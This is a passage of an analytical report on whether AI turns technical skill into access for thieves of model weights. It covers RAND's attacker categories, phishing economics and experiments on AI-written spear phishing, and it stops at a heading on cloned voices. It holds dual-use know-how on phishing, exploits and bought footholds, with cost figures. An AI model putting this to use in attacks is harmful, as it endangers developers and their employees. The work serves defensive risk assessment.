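# Can AI turn technical skill into access? Phishing, impersonation and automated bug finding against AI developers

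## What access is, and why it is counted separately from skill

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step to improve the model's answers. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model, so companies guard their weights against theft. Researchers who study how to protect weights usually begin by describing the thief's skill, money, time, equipment and access. Access means what the thief can already reach inside the company, for example through an account, a laptop, a place on the office network, a key to the building or a job.

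AI systems have become good at much of the technical work of breaking into computers. This can make attackers more skilled, and it may also help them gain access. If it does, a company that has prepared only for skilled outsiders and unskilled insiders will be unprepared for skilled attackers with insider access.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts and argued for guarding the weights above all else. Its reasoning was largely economic, since the weights are the product of a model's computing power, training data and years of algorithmic refinement. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750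 words. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

The other half of the case is that a developer loses control of a model once it is stolen. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND's lead author pointed out that a thief with a private copy escapes the monitoring and can retrain the refusals away. Nevo partly accepted the objection that a stolen model would soon be out of date where countries compete for economic advantage, though even there a theft might gain the thief years. The objection does little to reduce the worry about misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after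 its developer has released a better one.

### Outside, inside, and within reach of the weights

Break-ins happen in steps, which the word "access" tends not to distinguish. *Initial Access*, an entry in the reference material that the American non-profit MITRE maintains for security staff, describes how attackers gain a first foothold in a network. That foothold can last, for instance when the attacker holds a working account, but it can also end as soon as somebody changes a password.

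We distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with no access can do only what any member of the public can do, such as email staff or probe internet-facing servers. An attacker with a foothold controls something inside the organisation, perhaps a receptionist's laptop, but may not be able to reach anything valuable from it. An attacker with access to the weights controls an account or machine that can read the weights file. Getting from a foothold to the weights takes further work. Nevo separates entering a network from moving about within it, and notes that the weights may also be encrypted or held inside a protected device.

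The breach of the retailer Target is an example from outside AI. According to RAND, the attackers first broke into a heating and air conditioning contractor, used its connection to enter Target's network, and then reached the systems that held customers' data. The contractor's connection gave them a foothold, but they would have gained very little if they had stopped there.

RAND made the same distinction when it asked experts how feasible various attacks were. It told them not to count a flaw that let an intruder run code on some random company device with no useful permissions. The same flaw counted as a success if it brought the intruder closer to the weights, even if several more attacks had to follow. News reports of a hacked AI company may therefore describe a foothold that RAND would have scored as a failure.

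### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The categories apply to individual operations, so the same government can appear in more than one depending on how much it cares about the target. Each definition is a rough upper limit, so an OC2 operation is about as capable as the one in the OC2 definition, or less capable.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Equipment and prior access |
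|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No equipment in place, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack equipment, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with much less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Syndicates: major attack equipment, no access. Insiders: significant access to sensitive resources |
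| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast equipment, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level equipment and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

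RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the strongest states. It matches each category with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand operations of that capacity.

Later work has adopted this vocabulary. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a second RAND study, reproduced the five definitions unchanged and applied them to the theft of research know-how. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI data centres, took the top security level from the same source.

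Attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure. RAND says it is simplifying these differences "into a single scale", on which each category has, by definition, all the capacities of the categories below it. The scale makes attackers easy to compare, and a company needs something like it to say which attackers its defences should stop. RAND advises readers to adjust where the attackers they fear do not fit.

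The fit is worst at OC3. A criminal gang in this category has ten professionals, a million dollars and no access. A disgruntled employee in the same category, such as RAND's example of a senior member of the research team, may have no particular talent for hacking but already hold an account that the gang would pay a lot for. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either costs about the same, though it concedes that the necessary measures overlap only in part. Grouping attackers by defence cost doesn't show what AI would do for an OC3 attacker, because the gang lacks access and the employee lacks skill. A tool that supplies skill would give the employee what they were missing, even if it never provided a new password.

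Nevo uses arithmetic to show how people with access could leak a model's weights without any hacking skill. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the head of the company is 98 percent sure that each one will stay honest. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. The chance of a leak is then nearly two in three.

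Another oddity is that the scale only ascends, so read literally, it implies that an OC4 operation can reach everything an OC3 insider can. That may be fair, since an intelligence agency can bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. But access is then something a capable organisation can acquire rather than a fixed fact about the attacker.

### The premise under test

The premise that AI changes an attacker's skill but not the attacker's access has a strong version and a weak version, which need different evidence. In the strong version, skill never produces access, so outsiders can't get in until someone lets them in, however skilled they become. The weak version is a claim about method, that a researcher can assess skill while holding access fixed, without denying that skill can produce access.

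Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, holds the weak version. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes so that developers can state which attacker they have in mind before they test a model. Zhang writes that the attributes "can be varied independently while others are held constant". Access is not one of the six, and Zhang counts an insider's position as infrastructure, along with university laboratories and administrator rights. Zhang defines infrastructure as what the attacker already has, excluding anything they could acquire.

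A much older scheme shows how hard it is to keep access and skill separate. In *Categorizing Threat* (2007), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues scored access and knowledge separately and said there were "no inherent dependencies" between any two attributes. A few pages later they assumed that any group with high knowledge would have at least medium access, reasoning that expertise makes access easier to attain and harder to detect. This dependency probably comes from their definition of access as an ability to get a member of the group inside a restricted system. The means included corrupting a poorly protected network, so the definition already included skill. High access appears in only one of their eight attacker profiles, the most capable one, which also has high knowledge and hundreds of technical staff. No profile fits an employee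 with a powerful account and no technical training.

Experiments on AI and hacking put the weak version into practice. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They set 157 people the same hacking challenges and gave half of them AI tools. The differences in completing a whole attack were mostly too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, the AI tools raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out computing tasks itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved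 each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with little human guidance. Because the targets stayed the same, the comparison isolates a large change in skill. It cannot show how often such skill would get anyone into a defended company, because the practice systems were passive. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests against active defenders.

None of these works defends the strong version. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes deceiving employees and exploiting software flaws, both of which outsiders use to get in. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower less-resourced adversaries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats initial access as a step where AI might help, starting from a baseline of 60 percent for OC3 attackers. It records arguments on both sides, that AI could help an attacker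 adapt and debug exploits but would leave many defensive barriers in place. These arguments come from AI models standing in for experts, so they deserve limited weight.

What makes the strong version attractive, I suspect many readers will find, is an ambiguity in the phrase "prior access".

In RAND's definitions, access describes an attacker's position on the first day of an operation. No tool can change that starting position, so the premise is trivially true of it. The definitions don't cover whether the attacker is still outside a month later.

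Developers' policies depend on whether AI can turn technical skill into access. Zhang quotes Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework, in which the company judges that the low to medium resourced actors likely to gain most from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3 groups. That judgement is reliable only if AI does not also help those actors break in.

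### Two proposed routes from skill to access

One way to get access is social engineering, which means deceiving someone instead of breaking software. The most common form is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to many recipients, often with a link to a fake login page. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person or organisation. An employee who falls for it may hand over a working login, which gives the attacker the same access as the employee. This does not always take great technical skill. RAND notes that Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used spear phishing and related tricks to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. Tailoring used to take some human effort for each target, and RAND suspected in 2024 that spear phishing would be among the first methods of attack that AI improved. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled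 Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the expected gains as more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume. Better messages produce more access only if more people fall for them, or if the attacker can reach more people for the same money.

The other route to access is through flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed, so users have no update to install. RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product. The cheapest would use up the entire budget of an OC2 operation in the table of attackers, and an OC1 amateur could not afford one. An AI system that found such flaws for a few hundred dollars would therefore give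 small attackers something they cannot now afford. Old flaws can also give attackers access. The thieves who robbed the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the program's maker had fixed it. They used the flaw to record what the employee typed, and the employee's password then let them into sensitive company material.

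## Arguments and expert judgement on whether skill produces access

### How an outsider becomes an insider

The argument that skill produces access rests on the two routes just described. An outsider who deceives an employee or exploits a flaw starts with the skill and uses it to gain access. Afterwards, the intruder may be hard for the company's systems to distinguish from a member of staff.

RAND says that a company at SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, must assume that attackers have access or abilities it did not expect, perhaps because they have a zero-day or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. RAND's benchmark for this level calls for cutting the number of staff who can reach the model weights. RAND notes that this also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or take over employees' devices.

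The most serious reply is that even if all of this is true, AI may not add much. If footholds were already easy to get, making them easier to get changes little. Attackers lacked a way to get from the foothold to the thing worth stealing.

The reply has considerable merit. In 2024 RAND pointed to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also cited scan data in which about 40 percent of websites had known vulnerabilities or other detectable security problems, and described ready-made toolkits that let people with very little expertise probe for known flaws. None of this required AI. But getting a foothold somewhere on the internet is much easier than getting one in a particular company, and the reply holds only if the second is easy too.

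### What RAND's experts thought

RAND's ratings are the most direct expert evidence on whether outsiders can get into a chosen company. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, six worked on information security for governments, and six worked in the security industry. The rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. RAND first asked the experts for estimates, then invited corrections to tentative scores, and finally held workshops with experts. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods of attack, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. It also discarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that one type of attacker could not do something it had already done several times.

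The scores run from 1 to 5, and each stands for a range of probabilities. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND gave these scores to some of the methods that bear on access:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
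| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that users have not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting misconfigured systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
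| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Each score covers one operation against an average technology company that has only the widely available protections of SL1, including multifactor authentication and basic security training for new staff. As in the rest of RAND's work, an attack counts as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The score combines whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A tool could therefore raise the score by making an attack cheaper, without making anyone more skilled.

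Neither an OC1 amateur nor an OC2 professional has any access at the start, but the professional's chance of success is one step higher for both social engineering and zero-days. Some advantage of the professional therefore produces access more often. That advantage may not be skill alone, since the professional also has weeks instead of days and ten times the money.

The comparison between OC2 and OC3 is much less useful. RAND scored each category by whichever member was best at each attack, and OC3 includes insiders. The rise from 3 to 5 for expanding existing access may therefore be due in large part to employees who already have accounts. So the ratings are decent evidence against the strong version of the premise, that skill never produces access, but they are a poor guide to how much access a given amount of skill will produce.

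The scores give some idea of where AI could make a difference. Social engineering already scores 5 from OC3 upwards, so only small attackers have much room to improve. They have more room with zero-days. If an amateur acquired a gang's ability to find and exploit them, the amateur's chance of success would rise from at most 20 percent to between 60 and 80 percent.

Small changes at the bottom of the scale also have practical consequences, because RAND uses the scores to build its security levels. A level includes defences against an attack only if the attackers that level is meant to stop score above 1 for it. A rise from 1 to 2 therefore adds defences, whereas a rise from 4 to 5 does not. RAND marked social engineering as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly, but did not mark zero-days this way, which score 1 for amateurs.

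RAND reports that its experts differed relatively little about digital attacks, and that they agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. The scores for small attackers using social engineering or individual zero-days are therefore among the more reliable ones. RAND thinks its scores may be too low in general, because many attacks never become public. For a leading AI developer, however, they could well be too high, since such a company ought to have better defences than the average technology firm.

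Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put similar questions to 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts judged several attacks feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including social engineering and attacks that exploit exposed credentials or misconfigurations. According to the study, such attacks require little technical sophistication because they succeed mainly through failures in the defender's people and procedures.

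This result may not carry over to model weights. The experts considered the theft of research know-how, which can leak in a conversation, while the weights of a leading model can fill terabytes. They also answered yes or no for each attack, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score probably reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible more than how likely any one attempt is to succeed.

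Even so, the finding fits neither side's argument well. Amateurs who start without access can evidently gain some. But if an attack works because somebody left a password exposed, extra skill adds little, as the argument that footholds are easy to get would predict. AI might still help such an attacker look for exposed passwords in more places.

### Many attempts and shared defences

RAND warns that its scores apply to single operations and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^n.

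Suppose an attacker writes to 200 employees and each message has a 0.5 percent chance of producing a working login. The chance of getting at least one is 1−0.995^200, or about 63 percent. If AI makes each message three times as effective, raising its chance to 1.5 percent, the overall chance rises to about 95 percent. Sending 600 messages at the original 0.5 percent would give almost exactly the same result. AI can therefore help an attacker by increasing the number of messages, even if they are no more persuasive than a person's.

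RAND's scores cover whole operations, so this p is not one of them. A single operation may involve a great many messages. In the example, a campaign would still score 4 even if nearly every message failed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also separates the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage done. Across its nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of AI's effect. The three steps of an attack that AI helped most were gaining initial access, running malicious code and doing damage once inside. This is some evidence against the view that AI helps only where attackers had no difficulty, but it is weak because human experts supplied estimates for just one scenario and the researchers advise against basing decisions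 on the exact numbers.

The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful because employees of the same company share an email filter, a login system and a security team. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a shared defence stops every attempt, and a 10 percent chance that it stops none. The defence might be a phishing-resistant login, which depends on a physical key or device, so an employee cannot type it into a fake page. The attacker's 63 percent chance then falls to about 6 percent, and the 95 percent chance to about 10 percent. Better messages still raise the attacker's chances by half, but the gain is about 3 percentage points instead of 32. Sending more messages cannot raise the chance above 10 percent.

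An experiment that reports only an average success rate can hide this difference completely. An average of 0.5 percent per message could mean that every company is equally vulnerable, or that nine companies in ten are immune and messages to the tenth succeed 5 percent of the time. If an attacker sends 200 messages to a company picked at random, the chance of getting in is 63 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

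Attempts can affect one another in other ways. The first employee to report a suspicious message may lead the security team to block the rest. But an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for attempts on 200 different companies than on 200 colleagues, though the same exploit will work on companies that run the same vulnerable software.

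*Toward Quantitative Modeling* addresses part of the problem. It multiplies the probabilities of an attack's successive steps, each estimated on the condition that the previous step succeeded. Where an attacker has two alternative ways to complete a step, it assumes they are independent and uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which matches the formula above when n is 2 and both methods are equally likely to succeed.

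### What it costs to choose a target

More attempts help only attackers who could not afford them before. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has written several papers on the economics of attacks, prompted by the puzzle of why most people can ignore security advice and come to no harm. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he points out that even two million attackers would face two billion internet users, or a thousand each. Attackers who want money therefore have to choose whom to attack, and an attack makes sense only if the expected gain exceeds the cost (E{G} − C > 0). The gain is an average that includes all the failures, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash.

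Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Ordinary phishing is scalable, but spear phishing that draws on information about the target is not, because somebody has to research each target and the cost grows in proportion to their number. Spear phishing may succeed much more often, but not always by enough to justify the extra work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of passwords based on pets. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but discovering the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

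AI can do this kind of research and writing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that tailoring a message to one employee costs $50 when a person does it and 50 cents when an AI system does. The $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation would then pay for 200 messages tailored by a person or 20,000 tailored by AI, which is more than the number of employees at most companies. Tailored phishing would still not be scalable in Herley's sense, because the cost grows with every target, but money would no longer limit it. Detection might limit it instead, since Herley observes that attacks on large numbers of people are very visible and put defenders on alert.

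Cheaper attacks also make it easier to choose victims. Herley shows that the attacker needs some visible sign that is at least T/d times as common among profitable users as among the rest, where d is the share of users who would be profitable and T is the share of attacks that must succeed to cover costs. If one user in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the ratio is 500. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among those without it. If AI made each attack a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the required ratio would fall to 5, which a sign much less reliable than a mammogram could meet.

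Many people who were unprofitable to attack would then become worth attacking. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) describes the reverse case, in which the fraction of profitable victims that an attacker can profitably reach drops dramatically as such victims become rarer.

These economics have never done much to protect AI developers. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who spends effort on each target needs victims whose value is both visible and far above average. A handful of famous companies with models that are very expensive to train fit that description very well. A government that wants the weights doesn't need to make a profit. Making attacks easier to tailor probably matters more because it lets smaller attackers try and lets every attacker approach more of the staff than because it makes these companies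 more attractive targets.

### Buying a way in

An attacker who lacks the skill to get in can sometimes buy access. Criminals called access brokers sell footholds in other people's systems, and older prices suggest that the simplest footholds cost very little. Herley cites a market that paid roughly $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. Sellers asked fractions of a penny on the dollar for stolen login details.

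Herley's explanation for the low prices supports the argument from cheap footholds. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a "money mule", a person who receives the money and sends it on in a form the bank cannot recall. Mules are hard to recruit and soon become useless. Criminals therefore had plenty of passwords but few ways to profit from them. Someone trying to steal model weights could be in a similar position if they controlled a receptionist's laptop but could not reach the weights from it.

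The prices are more than ten years old, however, and mostly for consumers' computers and accounts, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to get into a chosen company. Suppose the company has 2,000 employees, each with one computer, among Herley's two billion users. Someone buying random machines would need a million of them to get, on average, one that belongs to an employee. That would cost $100,000 to $180,000 at the prices above, and the chance of getting at least one would still be only about 63 percent. An OC3 gang could afford this, but an OC2 professional could not. The estimate is crude, since a seller might sort machines by owner and companies protect their machines better than households do. It still shows that footholds can be almost free when bought in bulk, while a foothold in a particular company is expensive.

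Attackers can also buy exploits. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code on someone else's computer. An analyst might estimate its cost at $500,000, which is half of an OC3 gang's budget. RAND cautions that such figures overstate what a state would pay for one more operation, because a state can reuse capabilities it has already built. A drop in the cost of finding flaws should therefore help the gang more than a state's intelligence agency.

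Bribery works similarly. RAND scores bribing staff at 1 for the two smallest categories and 4 for OC3, where the budget reaches a million dollars. Some of that increase may again reflect the insiders RAND places in OC3. Still, someone who would never fall for a fake login page may accept a large enough bribe, and then the attacker's technical skill hardly matters.

### Where skill may not be enough

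Some kinds of access, such as a job at the company, do not obviously follow from technical skill, however much an attacker has. RAND's experts gave placing a candidate a score of 1 for all attackers below OC4, and under RAND's rule the SL3 benchmark need not include measures aimed specifically at planted employees. Its measures against disloyal staff would cover part of the gap. Employment is also the weakest example here, because an applicant whom the company never meets in person can lie about who they are, and lying convincingly takes skill.

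Physical presence is harder to fake, because someone has to enter the building or handle the machine and risk arrest. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, and at most 4 even for the most determined states. An AI system might help plan such an operation, but it would still need a willing person on site.

Legal powers belong almost entirely to governments, and a criminal gang cannot acquire them by getting better at hacking. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

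Interception depends on both position and skill. Eavesdropping and wiretaps score 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, the first category whose definition includes intercepting communication infrastructure. An attacker with a good enough exploit might break into a network provider and listen from there, but a state that can order the provider to cooperate could listen without one.

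## Experiments on people with AI-written phishing and cloned voices

Most experiments on AI-written phishing measure the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a harmless test message. Many employers already send such tests to train their staff, so researchers can study thousands of people during their ordinary work. The cost of each message also matters because it limits how many people an attacker can reach.

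### How AI caught up with expert writers

In 2023 IBM, which sells security services, sent a test email to more than 800 employees of a global healthcare organisation. Its own specialists wrote one version and an AI model wrote the other. The specialists' version had a click rate of 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for the AI version. If each version went to about half of the employees, that gap could easily be due to chance.

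Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) covers a longer period. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, so it benefits if customers think the threat is growing. It reported that AI-written messages were 31 percent less effective than those of its own experts in 2023, 10 percent less effective in November 2024 and 24 percent more effective in March 2025. The trade publication SecurityWeek described this as a 55 percent improvement in AI's performance, which is the sum of 31 and 24.

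The underlying rates look less dramatic. They appear in Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025):

| Author of the message | March 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human experts | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |

AI-written messages did slightly worse in 2025 than in 2023, but they overtook the experts' messages because the experts' rate fell by almost half. Hoxhunt replied that the relative figures are more informative than the absolute ones. That is reasonable if recipients became more careful over the two years, since AI would then have had to improve just to keep its rate steady. But the experts' messages may also have become weaker, or more familiar to people who see Hoxhunt's tests regularly. The series is decent evidence that AI caught up with one company's experts,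 but it gives little reason to think that phishing became more effective.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran a smaller but better documented comparison in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (preprint 2024, journal publication 2026). They used flyers and university mailing lists to recruit 101 volunteers, who agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. Of those who were sent an arbitrary scam email, 12 percent clicked, compared with 54 percent for an email by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI, and 56 percent for AI with human help. The AI system also researched its targets online. It produced an accurate and sufficient profile in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent.

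With about 25 people in each group, these rates are rough. The true rate for automated AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 71 percent. A formatting mistake also made the link much larger than intended in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, or 38 percent. These numbers are too small to show that the mistake caused the extra clicks, but the experts might have done worse without it.

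Even if the tie with experts is taken at face value, it means that expert-level phishing became cheap, not that the best attackers can now deceive a larger share of their targets. When Heiding's team researched and wrote to four targets by hand, each took about 34 minutes. The automated system cost about four cents per email. An attacker who already employs experts can therefore send more emails, while one who has none can come close to the experts' success rate.

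Building the system took an estimated 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. That roughly fits the several weeks available to an OC2 professional on RAND's scale, but exceeds the several days available to an OC1 amateur. The estimate predates today's coding agents, which would probably shorten the work.

### Personalised email for a whole university

Volunteers who sign up to receive emails and tell the sender what they study are unusually easy to reach. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, instead tested 7,741 employees of a German technical university. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. Most of these people received a personalised email written by AI, and 100 received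 one written by a researcher with expertise in phishing. A few hundred others with public information received a generic email, as did all the remaining employees.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

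The published click rate for personalised AI email is 10.0 percent because the researchers divided clicks by emails sent for that row, but by emails delivered for the others. The table uses emails delivered for every row.

According to the paper's abstract, AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a news page from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Different baselines could explain the difference, since 10.0 percent is 2.7 times the rate for generic AI email and 2.4 times the rate for generic human email.

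Both figures probably overstate the effect of personalisation. About 85 percent of the generic emails went to people without public information, who could not have received a personalised one and who clicked less often anyway. The fairer comparison is with the 547 employees who had public information but received a generic email, of whom 32 (5.9 percent) clicked. Compared with that group, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

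Some of that increase may come from the topic of the emails. The generic human email resembled earlier training messages at the same university, whereas the personalised ones varied in topic. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a hospital trial in which click rates ranged from 1.8 percent to 30.8 percent depending on the pretext, and two messages about passwords and accounts drew the fewest clicks. A review table in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) includes another field experiment in which one pretext reached 37.3 percent, against an average of 13.3 percent. Comparing one generic email with thousands of varied ones therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of the topic.

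The human expert did far better than AI here, which seems to contradict the tie between AI and experts in Heiding's study. The expert's sample of 99 is small, but even the low end of its plausible range, about 17 percent, is well above AI's 10.4 percent. The AI models may explain part of the difference, since Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single local machine, while Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024. Heiding's experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas Czybik's expert spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing to them. None of these experiments shows that AI beats an expert who researches each person and writes to them individually, although current models are much stronger than those either team used.

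AI's cost advantage is much clearer. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each, including the web searches. That is roughly 29 cents per click, compared with 29 minutes of an expert's time. The measured cost per email is also lower than the 50 cents that the invented example in the previous section assumed for tailoring a message.

Employees with the longest public profiles clicked about half as often as those with the shortest (6.3 percent versus 12.7 percent). Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to stray from the specific facts when given more material. The employees with long profiles may also have been more careful, since they clicked slightly less on generic email too, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the models' straying explains the lower click rate, employees with long profiles would lose this protection as models improve.

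All staff in the experiment received a warning and training material a week before the first message, which probably made them more careful and lowered the click rate. The university also exempted the sending server from its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers exposed to it.

Newer filters may do much better. When Heiding and colleagues tested the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, it detected 97.25 percent of the phishing messages and flagged no legitimate ones. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of ordinary mail, too much for any company to accept, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

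### From a click to a foothold

To steal a login, an attacker usually needs the person to click a link and then type a password into the page it opens. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, measured both steps at a large American university. They sent 9,129 employees one of six emails, three written by the AI model GPT-4 and three by a communications professional, none tailored to individuals. Among recipients of the AI emails, 12.15 percent clicked and 5.38 percent entered data, compared with 10.92 percent and 4.77 percent for the human emails. The AI email did significantly better than the human one for only one of the three pretexts.

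Overall, 1,052 people clicked and 463 entered data, so more than half of those who clicked went no further. The share of clickers who entered data varied by pretext, from about half for a message that seemed to come from their supervisor to less than a quarter for the weakest pretext. Multiplying a click rate by a fixed factor therefore cannot give the number of stolen logins.

It is also unknown how many of the 463 entries were working passwords, because the system deliberately did not store what people typed. The messages also appeared to come from accounts inside the university, so an attacker would first need to control such an account or imitate one convincingly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how an intruder who already has access to one account could get into others than about how an outsider could get into the first.

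Real phishing campaigns may capture data from a smaller share of the people who click than the university experiment did. Bethany and colleagues cite an earlier study of live phishing sites, in which at least 7.42 percent of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. At the university, 44 percent of clickers entered data. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 7.42 percent excludes visitors who gave up their credentials but suffered no fraud.

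Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker money, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, between 0.6 and 7.9 percent. They also assumed an average gain of $136 per victim. Their estimate that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable depends on these assumptions. It applies to ordinary fraud and has little bearing on attempts to steal one company's model weights.

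A stolen password may not give an attacker access. The company may require a second proof of identity or a phishing-resistant login. Security staff may notice a login from an unfamiliar device, or a colleague may report the phishing message before the attacker acts. If the login works, the attacker has a foothold, but the account may be able to do little more than read email.

An attacker with an exploit for the victim's browser could take over the computer as soon as the victim clicks the link and the page opens, without asking for a password. Such exploits are expensive, which may be why most phishers do not use them. None of the experiments tested this kind of attack, and none let a simulated attacker try to log in.

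### Telling cloned voices and faces from real ones

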